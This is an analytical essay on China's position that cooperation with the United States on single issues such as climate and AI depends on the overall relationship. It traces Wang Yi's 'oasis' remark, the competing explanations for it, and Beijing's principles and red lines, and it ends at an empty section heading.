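# Beijing's position that cooperation on single issues depends on the overall US–China relationship

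## What the position is and who states it

The governments of China and the United States disagree about whether they can work together on a shared danger while they quarrel over other things. Washington has usually held that they can, and that the two countries should cooperate on climate change, drug trafficking or the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and compete elsewhere. Beijing has answered that the two cannot be separated, and that cooperation on any one problem depends on the overall relationship, meaning the general political state of US–China ties. Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the best-known statement of this position in September 2021, when he warned the American climate envoy John Kerry that an oasis surrounded by desert will itself become desert. Chinese officials have continued to say similar things under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, who met Xi Jinping three times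 in 2026.

"Doctrine" is an analyst's label for this position. No Chinese document sets it out as a rule, with a list of the issues it covers or the American acts that would stop talks. Officials say much the same thing in speeches, press briefings and meeting summaries, sometimes as a complaint and sometimes as a prediction. They occasionally omit it. In October 2026, for example, Wang told two American visitors that both countries have the capability and the responsibility to govern AI well together, and the account in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) contains no condition about the wider relationship.

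### Linking issues and keeping them apart

Functional cooperation is joint work by two governments on one practical problem, much as two neighbors can split the cost of clearing a shared drain even if they dislike each other. Issue linkage means making progress on one issue depend on conduct in another, as when one neighbor refuses to pay for the drain until the other stops parking across the driveway. Compartmentalization means handling each issue separately, so the neighbors clear the drain every fall even if they are still arguing about the parking.

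In 2021, American officials wanted to keep climate separate from other disputes with China. Kerry called climate a "critical standalone issue" that January, as Axios (2021) recalled. In July, his adviser Jonathan Pershing told US lawmakers that the climate talks had so far not covered reports of forced labor in China's solar industry. He said climate and human rights abuses were things "we can separate out". CNN's *The US and China can't get along* quoted him alongside Wang's reply that they could not be separated. There is precedent for the American view. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes. This shows that bitter rivals can cooperate on a single issue despite their other disputes, but not whether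 a government that says it will refuse to do so means it.

Wang had argued for linkage months before the oasis statement. In *Focusing on Cooperation and Managing Differences* (2021), he said the United States should not keep challenging China over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong while expecting Chinese help on the issues that matter to Washington. But he gave this speech, by video to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, one day after Xi had joined President Biden's climate summit and shortly after the two governments had issued a joint climate statement. In it he named climate, the response to COVID-19 and trade as the leading areas for joint work. So Wang was disputing the terms on which Washington proposed to cooperate on climate, rather than refusing to cooperate.

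### Compete, cooperate, confront

Those terms came from a formula that Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, had announced seven weeks earlier. He said in a speech, covered in PBS's *Blinken says China poses challenge to U.S. foreign policy* (2021), that the relationship with China would be "competitive when it should be, collaborative when it can be" and "adversarial when it ...". Under this formula, the United States would in effect make compartmentalization its general policy, sorting issues into categories and handling each category by its own rules.

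Wang objected to sorting the relationship into cooperation, competition and confrontation. In his April speech he said that doing so blurred the "mainstream" of the relationship with its "sub-stream" and left the whole without direction. He added that China had no intention of competing with the United States and that confrontation would leave both sides worse off, so cooperation was the only proper course. He also insisted that cooperation run in both directions, without one side "upping the ante and putting its interests first". Put less diplomatically, his complaint is that the Americans decide which issues go in which category, asking for partnership where they need China and applying pressure elsewhere.

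In May 2022 Blinken changed the slogan to "invest, align, compete". Li Wei, a scholar at Renmin University quoted in Beijing Review's *China should remain resolute in the face of shifting U.S. policy*, interpreted this as a plan to compete with China wherever Washington thought it should contain it. In *The (Biden) Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2022), Blinken still proposed cooperation, and on more issues than before: climate, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, fentanyl, food supplies and macroeconomic coordination. He kept these issues apart from everything else, saying the United States would work with China on them because doing so served American interests and because the world expected it of great powers, "not as a favor" and never in return for giving up its principles. He added that "no country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues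 because of bilateral differences." The Diplomat (2022) read that sentence as a dig at Beijing's earlier claim about climate. According to China Daily (2022), Wang replied within days that Washington should drop its "trichotomy" and adopt three principles of China's choosing, the first of them mutual respect.

Blinken is right that cooperation is no favor, but only where both governments want the same thing about equally. If a warming climate or a runaway AI system would hurt China as much as anyone, Beijing harms itself by holding back. Where Washington wants cooperation more, as with fentanyl that kills Americans, Beijing has an obvious motive to ask for something in return.

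The second Trump administration has changed the tone of US policy toward China more than its conduct. It speaks of a "balance of power" and a "stable peace" where its predecessor spoke of strategic competition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a research office of the US Congress. A Congressional Research Service brief on trade (2026) also notes that the national security strategy of November 2025 does not name China as a competitor. But the administration has kept up trade and defense measures against China, and The Star's *Trump's China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration* (2026) describes a president at odds with the harder line of his own government.

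### Who speaks for China

Xi, as president and head of the Communist Party, sets the phrase that describes the overall relationship, and officials below him repeat it. The current phrase is a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", adopted at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Asia Society's *China 5* reported that Chinese officials were presenting it as guidance for the next three years and beyond, and that the White House had echoed it. The Reagan Foundation's *Slouching Toward Beijing*, a critical American account of the summit, describes Washington's acceptance of the Chinese wording as the summit's most notable outcome.

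The foreign minister usually makes this argument. Wang also sits on the party's Political Bureau, its senior leadership body, which gives him more authority than the ministry alone would. Qin Gang, who was foreign minister for part of 2023, was just as blunt about American policy in his first press briefing (Zhao, *US actions push 'guardrails' off track*, 2023). The position stayed the same when the minister changed. In July 2023, Wang told Kerry that climate cooperation was advancing "under the overall climate" of the two countries' relations (Hong Kong Free Press, *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation*, 2023).

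Foreign Ministry spokespeople restate the position at daily briefings. On September 28, 2026, spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was willing to continue government talks with the United States on AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he called such exchanges "integral to the vision" of the constructive relationship that Xi had named. This looks like a friendlier version of the old position, in which the AI talks are part of the overall relationship and do not stand on their own. It is weak evidence, though, because Guo was answering a question about global AI governance and did not say that China would end the talks if relations soured.

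Spokespeople for the Commerce Ministry cover tariffs and export controls, and AI falls partly within their remit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September 2026. A Chinese statement bearing on AI cooperation may therefore come from either ministry, and the two have different interests to protect.

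Much of the evidence comes from readouts, which are governments' own published summaries of meetings. The other side's readout may differ. The oasis statement became public through the Chinese readout of Wang's video call with Kerry, which China Daily (2021) carried in English. Readouts are good evidence of policy because officials choose the words knowing that foreign governments and their own subordinates will read them for guidance. The same idea appears in 2021 and again in 2023, so it is safe to conclude that Beijing wants Washington to believe it.

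Official readouts are poor evidence of what the two sides traded in private, because each government can leave out whatever it conceded or would rather not promise in public. After the May 2026 summit, the American side announced a Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, but the Reagan Foundation found no mention of it in the Chinese readout. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi described relations as generally stable and positive. The fuller Korean-language version, Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), covers trade, drugs, online fraud and AI safety but does not mention AI chips. Ng (2026) reported that evening, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that disputes over those chips and over export controls remained open.

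When Wang spoke in April 2021, only his opening remarks were on the record. The conversation and questions that followed were not for attribution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With State Councilor Wang Yi of China*. If he softened the position or set terms for it that day, he did not do so publicly. The English wording of his remarks also varies. In the ministry's text, the United States "should not" challenge China on Taiwan and still expect cooperation, while in the Council's transcript it "cannot". "Should not" is a reproach, while "cannot" comes close to saying that the thing is impossible, so an argument that depends on a single English verb is weak.

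### The dispute over Taiwan

Taiwan comes first among the matters on which Beijing says its cooperation depends. The island is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people. After the Communist Party won the Chinese civil war in 1949 and founded the People's Republic on the mainland, the defeated government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan but regards it as part of China. Xi has said that China will strive for "peaceful reunification" but will never promise to renounce force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). In his 2021 speech, Wang called Taiwan the most important and sensitive issue between the two countries and described China's policy on it as a red line the United States must not cross.

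The United States recognized the government on Taiwan as the government of China until January 1, 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing. In the accompanying communiqué, Washington said that it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. American policy has since relied on the distinction between acknowledging that position and endorsing it. Under its one-China policy, the United States keeps official relations with Beijing and unofficial ones with Taiwan. Beijing refers instead to a one-China *principle*, under which Taiwan's status is already settled.

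Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in the same year. The act directs the United States to supply Taiwan with enough arms to defend itself, and makes it American policy to keep the capacity to resist an attack or coercion against the island. It does not specify whether American forces would fight, which is known as strategic ambiguity. Arms sales have been a grievance for Beijing ever since. In a 1982 communiqué with Beijing, Washington said that it intended to reduce them gradually. President Reagan also sent Taiwan a set of assurances that year, including one that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing before selling arms to Taiwan. PBS's *Why relations between China and Taiwan are so tense* notes that Beijing has repeatedly urged Washington to stop selling weapons to Taiwan and to cease contact with its government.

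The United States has lately begun linking the arms sales to other issues too. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a package worth $11 billion, the largest ever. While in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that he was holding a further $14 billion "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip". On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed the sales "in great detail". Secretary of State Marco Rubio testified the next month that the United States does not consult China on the sales and that its Taiwan policy had not changed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and no readout shows what Trump offered, if anything. In early November the second package was still stalled, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026).

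Two weeks later in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese readout, Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Blinken had said the same in 2022, so this was not a new concession. In the same readout, Xi asked Washington to keep doing the right thing on Taiwan so that relations as a whole suffer no major setback.

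## The claim that cooperation cannot outlast wider hostility

Wang made the oasis statement on a video call on September 1, 2021, while Kerry was in the Chinese port city of Tianjin for climate talks. The official English summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), begins with the detail that Kerry had requested the call. Wang first called cooperation "the only right choice" for two major countries. He then said that relations had soured mainly because the United States had made "a major strategic miscalculation about China", and he quoted the proverb that whoever tied the bell must untie it. Before turning to climate, he said Washington should stop treating China as a rival, end what he saw as efforts to hold the country back around the world, respond to two lists and three "bottom lines" that China had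 already put forward, and work with China on the basis of mutual respect "instead of one-way traffic".

Wang attributed the word "oasis" to the American side. He said Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but an oasis "all surrounded by deserts" would sooner or later become desert too. Kerry's own term in January had been "standalone issue", which does not imply, as "oasis" does, that the surroundings are a threat. Anyone who accepts the word "oasis" has therefore partly accepted Wang's conclusion. In his next sentence, Wang said directly that climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations".

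English-language news reports worded this differently. In the Reuters report *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (Stanway, 2021), the desert already surrounds the oasis, which could turn to desert "very soon". The ministry's English presents the desert only as a hypothesis and gives the timing as "sooner or later". CNN and *U.S.-China strain creeps into climate talks* (Buckley and Friedman) also have "sooner or later", though CNN uses "degraded" for the oasis. Xinhua (2021) went further than the ministry in its English paraphrase, in which cooperation "cannot sustain without an improved bilateral relationship", so relations would have to improve rather than just stop getting worse.

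The timing in Wang's claim matters most. He said "sooner or later", which sets no deadline, so no single agreement can prove him wrong. If he had said "very soon", the joint climate declaration that the two governments issued at Glasgow ten weeks later would be evidence against his claim.

Kerry gave reporters his answer the next day, saying he had told the Chinese leaders that "climate is not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon". In the longer version that Buckley and Friedman quote, he added that it was "a global, not bilateral, challenge". This does not really answer Wang's prediction about what would happen to cooperation, though it is hard to fault as a view of how governments ought to treat climate change. The claim that climate is "not partisan" was also questionable, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement under one president and rejoined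 it under the next.

### Earlier and later versions

The idea was at least seven months old by then. On January 27, 2021, a week after Biden took office, a reporter asked Kerry how he would persuade China to negotiate when relations were so poor. According to the White House transcript (2021), Kerry mentioned the theft of intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea, and said that such issues "will never be traded for anything that has to do with climate". But he said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize" because China produced about 30 percent of the world's emissions.

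The next day the state broadcaster CCTV asked Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about Kerry's remark on trading. Zhao replied that China was ready to cooperate on climate, but that cooperation in specific areas, "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill", was closely linked with relations as a whole (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021). Global Times and CGTN (2021), both Chinese state outlets, left the winter out of their English versions, which makes the comparison rather puzzling because the greenhouse is there to protect the flowers from the cold.

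Zhao said climate cooperation needed better relations, but another Chinese official said nearly the reverse on the same day. Xie Zhenhua, then an adviser to the environment ministry and soon to be Kerry's counterpart, told a Hong Kong forum that China wanted to restart climate cooperation. The Chinese text of his remarks adds a hope that this would help improve relations between the two countries, but the opening of the English version, Xie Zhenhua (2021), in *Converting Rivalry into Win-Win Cooperation*, omits it.

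On July 21, Zhao again tied cooperation in specific areas to the "overall picture" of relations (CGTN, 2021). Five days later, in talks with US Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman, Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng criticized Blinken's formula of competition, collaboration and confrontation. In remarks published as *Xie Feng* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), he called it "a thinly veiled attempt to contain and suppress China". He said the adversarial part was the real policy, the collaborative part an expediency and the competitive part a "narrative trap". He ended by asking, "Do bad things and get good results. How is that ever possible?"

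Officials did not always hold to this line. In March 2022 Qin Gang, then ambassador in Washington, told a forum on energy innovation that China wanted to put more "positive energy" into the relationship and that climate cooperation provided it. The Diplomat's *With Kerry in Beijing, China Signals It Will Go Its Own Way* (2023) cites the speech as a sign that Beijing was then still considering keeping climate separate from the wider relationship.

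By the time Kerry returned to Beijing in July 2023, a dispute over Taiwan had interrupted climate talks for eleven months. Wang's language was milder than in 2021. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese diplomat meets US special presidential envoy for climate* (2023) reports him saying that climate cooperation had great potential but could not be achieved without the support of the two peoples and "the general environment of China-US relations". He did not mention a desert or a strategic miscalculation, and he expressed hopes instead of demands: that Washington would pursue a "rational, pragmatic and positive" China policy, keep to the one-China principle and handle Taiwan properly. The 2021 summary does not name Taiwan. Kerry replied, in Xinhua's account, that the United States adheres to its one-China *policy*, so neither man adopted the other's wording. The metaphor still appeared in Chinese commentary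 that day, in Liu's *Climate oasis requires actions by US* (2023), published in China Daily's Hong Kong edition.

The oasis metaphor conflates three arguments that rest on different premises. The causal argument is that hostility destroys the trust and political room that cooperation needs. The fairness argument is that a country cannot expect help from a state it is suppressing. The bargaining argument is that Washington benefits from Chinese cooperation and should give something in return.

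### Hostility as a cause

The causal argument fits the oasis metaphor best, because sand can bury an oasis without anyone deciding that it should. Its premises are that cooperation needs trust and public support, that disputes over other issues deplete both, and that cooperation on any single issue cannot build enough trust and support to replace what is lost.

Chinese officials sometimes made this argument to Kerry in general terms. Wang referred in 2023 to the support of the two peoples. Xinhua's *Vice-premier meets US climate envoy via video link* (2021) reports that Vice-Premier Han Zheng emphasised trust when he spoke to Kerry the day after the oasis statement. Wu's Global Times article *Senior Chinese officials talk to Kerry, 'show sincerity' on climate* (2023) contains a more concrete version, which is that climate cooperation also involves clean-energy supply chains and technologies,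 so it can advance only when relations as a whole are improving. This is more persuasive than general talk of trust. If solar panels and batteries are both a means of cutting emissions and the subject of a trade dispute, climate envoys cannot settle everything between themselves, however well they get on.

American critics of compartmentalization made much the same argument. Michael McCaul, the lead Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kerry that climate and human rights were "intertwined" because China dominates solar supply chains that run through Xinjiang, where he believed producers were using slave labor. His remarks are in the committee's *McCaul Warns Kerry CCP Human Rights Abuses Cannot be Compartmentalized*. Senator Mitt Romney pressed Pershing on the same problem at a hearing on July 21, 2021, and Pershing replied with his remark about separating the two issues.

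The Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript *Combating Climate Change in East Asia and the Pacific* (2021) shows how he thought this would work. The United States could set standards to keep out goods made with forced labor and build supply chains that did not rely on Xinjiang. It wanted China both to act on climate and to stop the abuses, and he saw no need to choose between the two demands.

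CNN presented Pershing's words as if they contradicted Wang's, but Pershing spoke six weeks before the oasis statement. He gave good reasons to think that Washington could pursue both aims at once, but none to think that Beijing would tolerate it. His remedy, buying solar panels elsewhere, might even make things worse. Xie Feng included "decoupling" and "cutting off supplies" in his list of American offenses the week after Pershing spoke, and the plan could easily look like both.

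A more serious difficulty for the causal argument is that cooperation can also build trust. Xie Zhenhua, Qin Gang and Kerry had all suggested this. In the ministry's own summary of the 2021 call, Kerry says that climate work would create openings for dealing with other difficulties in the relationship. He was still arguing this two years later, in DW's *Climate could reset US-China relations, says US envoy* (2023). There is a little evidence for it. Kerry and Xie held more than 20 virtual meetings during Biden's first year, and Asia Society judged that these had increased trust even though they led to no major announcement. (Asia Society is not neutral here, since the president of its policy institute had organized climate dialogues with Xie in 2020.) If that judgment is right, cooperation on an issue can build some of the trust it needs, and the argument's third premise is too strong.

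Wang was also predicting an outcome that his own government helps decide. If he predicts that climate talks will end and Beijing then ends them, the prediction comes true, but this is not evidence that trust had run out.

### Asking for help while applying pressure

In January 2021 Zhao said that nobody should imagine they could ask for China's understanding and support while they "blatantly interfere in China's domestic affairs". This is the fairness argument, which Xie Feng put more bluntly in his question about bad deeds and good results. Yang Jiechi, who then outranked Wang in Chinese diplomacy, took a similar view when he spoke to Kerry on September 2. He blamed the state of relations on "a series of erroneous acts by the United States", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021).

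The argument assumes that Chinese cooperation is a form of help Washington is asking for, that a state has no claim on help from a country it harms, and that the United States is harming China. Most people would accept the second assumption in ordinary life. Washington would dispute the third, saying it is responding to Chinese conduct in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the South China Sea.

The first premise looks weakest on climate. In the same answer, Zhao called climate change a common challenge that no single country could solve. If so, joint work on it is not a favor to the United States, as Blinken later pointed out. Alex Wang, a climate expert at UCLA, told Stanway that Chinese leaders have long said they act on climate because it benefits China and the world, and that if so, "U.S.-China tensions should not slow Chinese climate action". The Diplomat (2021) observed that Chinese officials'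 "bombast" left out China's own pressing reasons to act. Pershing told the senators that China's coal construction was incompatible with its targets, but also that China had historically done more than it promised and had beaten its renewable energy goals.

This reply is right about emissions cuts but proves less about cooperation, because China can cut emissions for its own sake and still refuse to work with the United States on cutting them faster. Kerry had gone to Tianjin to seek faster cuts. He told reporters afterward that China had added more than 200 gigawatts of coal power in five years and was planning about 200 more. If China built it all, he said, the rest of the world could not hold warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius.

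Xi drew the same distinction in July 2023, while Kerry was in Beijing. He told a national conference on environmental protection that the pace and intensity of China's work on its carbon goals "should and must be determined by the country itself", free from outside interference. His statement is consistent with Alex Wang's view that China acts for its own reasons, but it gave Kerry little reason to expect that he could influence the pace.

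Some of the Chinese complaint was about fairness within climate policy. Li Shuo, then a policy adviser at Greenpeace in China, told CNN that Beijing was aggrieved because the United States was "not doing enough domestically" while pointing a finger at China. In 2023 Premier Li Qiang told Kerry that developed countries should lead in reducing emissions and deliver the money they had promised. Even if justified, this complaint does not support linking climate to Taiwan or technology, because Washington could answer it in full by cutting its own emissions and providing the promised money, without changing anything else in its China policy.

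China also applies this position inconsistently. As The Diplomat pointed out in 2023, it often asks its neighbors to do what it refuses to do with the United States. It wants India to set aside their border dispute, and Southeast Asian countries to set aside their maritime disputes, so that cooperation can continue elsewhere. If it is unfair to seek a country's cooperation while pressing it on matters it considers vital, India could reasonably make the same complaint to Beijing. The inconsistency is much less puzzling if Beijing is bargaining, because a bargaining government will link issues only where it gains from doing so.

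### Cooperation at a price

The bargaining argument assumes that Washington wants Chinese cooperation more than Beijing wants American cooperation, that Beijing can tolerate the consequences of holding back, and that Washington has something to offer in return. Chinese officials do not put it this way in public, but Shi does in *Climate crisis*, a column for the South China Morning Post. In Shi's account, Beijing saw American climate diplomacy as part of a grand bargain with a rival power, but Kerry had no authority beyond climate and the Biden administration refused to trade concessions for climate progress, which left him in "an almost impossible position".

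Kerry had ruled out such a trade himself in January, and CCTV put this remark to Zhao before Zhao talked about greenhouse flowers. Kerry did not help himself in September either when, according to Caixin Global (2021), he stressed to Yang Jiechi that the world could not solve the climate crisis without China's full engagement. That was probably true, but it was an odd thing to tell someone who might be about to ask for concessions in return.

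A remark that the ministry left out of its summary weakly supports the same conclusion. In CGTN's *Improved China-U.S. ties needed for climate change cooperation* (2021), Wang tells Kerry that everyone who met him in Tianjin would have to spend two weeks in quarantine, and that "we're willing to pay that price". Wang offered this as proof of sincerity, but it also presents the talks as requiring effort from China, which would suit a negotiator who wanted something in return.

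In The Diplomat's *Li Shuo on China-US Climate Diplomacy* (2021), Li Shuo said a common view in Washington was that the Chinese were using climate talks to extract concessions on other issues, which he thought was plainly wrong. He asked what China had received for pledging carbon neutrality, promising to stop building coal plants abroad, or ratifying the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had not yet ratified the amendment. Xi announced the halt to overseas coal only weeks after the Tianjin talks, with no apparent American concession. Li also saw an American win in the April joint statement from Shanghai, which left out the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries bear more of the burden.

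These examples are good evidence that China was not trading emissions cuts for concessions. They do not rule out a narrower bargain, in which China cuts emissions on its own schedule but withholds joint statements and working groups with the United States. The Shanghai statement had identified eight areas for practical cooperation, while the Tianjin talks, where Wang took part for the first time, ended without a joint statement. China would have lost very little by withholding one, and Kerry visibly wanted one before the Glasgow conference. But two meetings are too few to show a strategy, and the two sides may have had nothing new to agree on.

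### What each argument predicts

The three arguments lead to different expectations about which talks stop, when they stop and what restarts them.

| | Causal | Fairness | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which talks stop | Those that need the most trust or public support; routine contacts between officials last longer | Those that Washington has asked for, even if China benefits from them too | Those that Washington values more than Beijing does; talks that Beijing needs carry on |
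| When they stop | Gradually, with no clear date | Soon after an American act that Beijing regards as a wrong | When the loss hurts Washington most, for example before a summit or a major conference |
| What restarts them | A lasting improvement in relations | An end to the offending act, or some form of amends | A concession, which may concern a different issue |

A sudden stop counts against the causal argument, at least as a complete explanation, because trust does not usually disappear in a day. It is less useful for telling whether Beijing is acting on fairness or bargaining. Suppose that the United States announces a large arms sale to Taiwan and Beijing cancels climate talks the next day. Beijing may be refusing to help a country that has wronged it, or it may be using the talks as leverage against the next sale. Whether Beijing also cancelled talks that it wanted for itself, such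 as talks on tariffs, would be some evidence, but a government acting on fairness alone might keep those going, since they are not a favor to anyone. The way talks restart is probably a better test. If they resume while the weapons are still being delivered, the offense has not ended, and something other than fairness brought Beijing back.

Restarts can be ambiguous too. The Diplomat noted that Kerry's 2023 visit came after trips to China by Blinken and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, and concluded that a general thaw had made the climate talks possible. This sequence fits the causal argument. But Beijing may want visits by senior American officials, in which case the same sequence looks like an exchange of climate talks for visits.

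Officials' statements are an even poorer guide, because a government that is bargaining has good reason to present its demands as a forecast. "Cooperation will wither if relations stay bad" gives less offense than a list of demands and is easier to back away from later. Officials in Beijing may also mean different things by it. An environment official who repeats the line may be worried about losing public support for joint work, while a colleague in the Foreign Ministry may be thinking of the next arms sale.

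## What Beijing means by mutual respect

When Chinese officials say what they want from the United States, they usually begin with a principle and attach their demands to it. At their video meeting in November 2021, Xi gave Biden three principles: mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation. Chinese statements have repeated them in the same order since.

Xi said mutual respect means that each country respects the other's social system and development path, its "core interests and major concerns", and its right to develop. He said peaceful coexistence means no conflict and no confrontation, and win-win cooperation means seeking shared gains and dropping the idea that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

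Washington agrees that war should be avoided, and almost any government could endorse win-win cooperation. Mutual respect is harder for Washington to accept because Beijing takes it to include respect for China's "core interests". In Chinese diplomacy, this term covers the matters on which Beijing says it will not compromise, chiefly Communist Party rule, sovereignty over the territory China claims (including Taiwan) and continued economic development. An American official who promises to respect China's core interests may mean it as a courtesy, while a Chinese official understands it as a commitment that affects US arms sales to Taiwan.

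Beijing still invokes the three principles. On September 24, 2026, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that the latest round of trade talks had followed them, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That round included the first session of the US–China AI dialogue.

### From Tianjin to Lima

Wang made the most detailed demands on July 26, 2021, four months before Xi named the principles to Biden. He gave Wendy Sherman, who was visiting Tianjin, three "bottom lines". He said the United States must not challenge, slander or try to subvert China's path and political system. It must not obstruct China's development, and so must lift sanctions, high tariffs and restrictions on technology. It must also not infringe China's sovereignty or territorial integrity, a demand he applied to Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong as well as Taiwan.

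Xie Feng gave Sherman two lists on the same day. The first was of American "wrongdoings" that Beijing said had to stop, including visa restrictions on Communist Party members and their families, sanctions on Chinese officials, pressure on Chinese companies, and the request that Canada extradite Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. The second covered individual cases, such as US rejections of student visa applications and harassment of Chinese diplomatic missions.

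These lists are much easier to negotiate over than the bottom lines, because Washington could meet the demands on them and both governments could tell whether it had. The United States withdrew the extradition request that September, after Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors, and she flew home. Washington can't meet the demand "do not slander China's system" in the same way, because a single speech in the Senate would breach it and no American president can stop senators from giving speeches.

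When Qin Gang met the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, in May 2023, he moved from general principles to demands about Taiwan. According to *Qin Gang Meets with US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he first committed China to the three principles and said he hoped the United States would "do some soul-searching". He compared the relationship to a shirt on which the first button has to go in the right hole. He then said that Washington must respect China's bottom lines and red lines, and in particular must stop "hollowing out the one-China principle" and supporting Taiwanese separatists.

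Xi gave the shortest version of what Beijing means by mutual respect at his last meeting with Biden, in Lima in November 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary lists "four red lines" that "must not be challenged": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. Xi called them the most important guardrails of the relationship, borrowing the term "guardrails" from the Biden administration.

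The Tianjin bottom lines already covered most of this. The main change is that democracy and human rights now have their own line, whereas in 2021 Wang treated Xinjiang and Tibet as questions of sovereignty. Sources disagree about how new the red lines were. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates all four to Xi's meeting with Biden in Bali in 2022. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought that Wang had put them to Blinken earlier and that Lima was probably their first use between leaders. The Chinese readout from Bali covered all four subjects but used the term "red line" only for Taiwan, so the ministry's later account makes the position look more settled in 2022 than it was.

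The same overview compares the relationship to a mansion, with the three principles as its dome, the red lines as its foundation and five areas of joint effort as its pillars. By the ministry's dates, Xi set out the principles in 2021, the red lines in 2022 and the areas of joint effort in 2023. Beijing likes to build agreements in this order, settling principles and limits before areas of cooperation.

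Xi also attached requests to each red line. On Taiwan, he asked the United States to "unequivocally" oppose independence and support China's peaceful reunification. On development, he objected to "small yard, high fences", Washington's phrase for strict controls on a limited set of technologies, and said the United States should not stretch the idea of national security to contain other countries. According to Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, he added that neither country should deprive the other of its right to develop in order to keep its own lead.

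The Council on Foreign Relations read the red lines as Xi's attempt to set the terms for Trump's second presidency. That seems right, since Biden had two months left in office and could not have delivered much. *Xi Jinping's Four Red Lines Ring False* (2024), in the Washington Times, is harsher, calling them a cynical attempt to dress up the party's paranoia as nationalism. Whatever the motive, Xi is asking for more than most people mean by respect, because his list combines a territorial claim with immunity from criticism over human rights.

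### Principles first, details later

Americans who have studied negotiations with China say that Chinese negotiators try to settle general principles before any details. Lucian Pye, a political scientist, interviewed American and Japanese businesspeople for *Chinese Commercial Negotiating Style* (1982). Their Chinese counterparts tended to open by asking for agreement on generalities. The visitors often agreed readily because the language sounded harmless, and were later accused of violating its spirit. Richard Solomon, who had worked on China policy in the Nixon White House, described much the same practice between governments in *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* (1999), but added that when Beijing really wants a deal, it will accept details that fit badly with its opening principles.

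The history of Taiwan arms sales closely fits the description in both books, though they draw mainly on talks from the 1970s and 1980s, and Western diplomats sign framework agreements too. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States agreed that countries should base their relations on respect for "the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all states" and on non-interference. This committed Washington to nothing specific about Taiwan. Ten years later, the 1982 communiqué on arms sales repeated these principles, noted that both sides had confirmed them in 1972 and 1979, and stated that they governed all aspects of the relationship. The American statement about gradually reducing arms sales comes three paragraphs later.

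Once both governments have accepted a principle, Beijing can object to an arms sale by saying that the United States has broken its word, instead of arguing over whether the sale is wise or provocative. American officials then have to explain why the sale is consistent with the principle. Xi appealed to existing commitments in Lima, where he said that the three joint communiqués "must be observed". He mentioned the one-China principle alongside them as if the United States had agreed to it too, which it has not.

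The principle has not stopped Washington from selling weapons to Taiwan, which it was still doing more than forty years after the 1982 communiqué. The 1972 and 1982 communiqués gave Beijing a lasting grievance based on text that Washington had agreed to. Beijing can use that grievance in negotiations, but cannot block the sales with it.

In 2013 Xi proposed a "new model of major-country relations" (often translated as "a new type of great power relations") based on no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation. Some American officials were willing to use the phrase at first. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said that November that the United States wanted to "operationalize" a new model of relations between major powers. Three days later China declared an air defense zone over the East China Sea that covered islands administered by Japan, an American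 ally, and the phrase became harder to defend in Washington. According to *In Washington, Xi got the word he wanted* (Yew 2026), the Obama administration never fully embraced the formula because "mutual respect" might oblige it to defer to Beijing on core interests, including Taiwan.

The phrase returned under Trump in March 2017, when his first secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, stood beside Wang in Beijing and recited nearly the whole formula, including "mutual respect". Chinese state media were delighted, and American critics said he had endorsed Beijing's core interests without realizing it. The United States began a trade war with China the following year. This is probably the best evidence that the United States can adopt the phrase without changing its policy, although Tillerson was speaking only for himself at a press appearance, and Beijing could not cite a text that a president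 had agreed to.

### The formula of 2026

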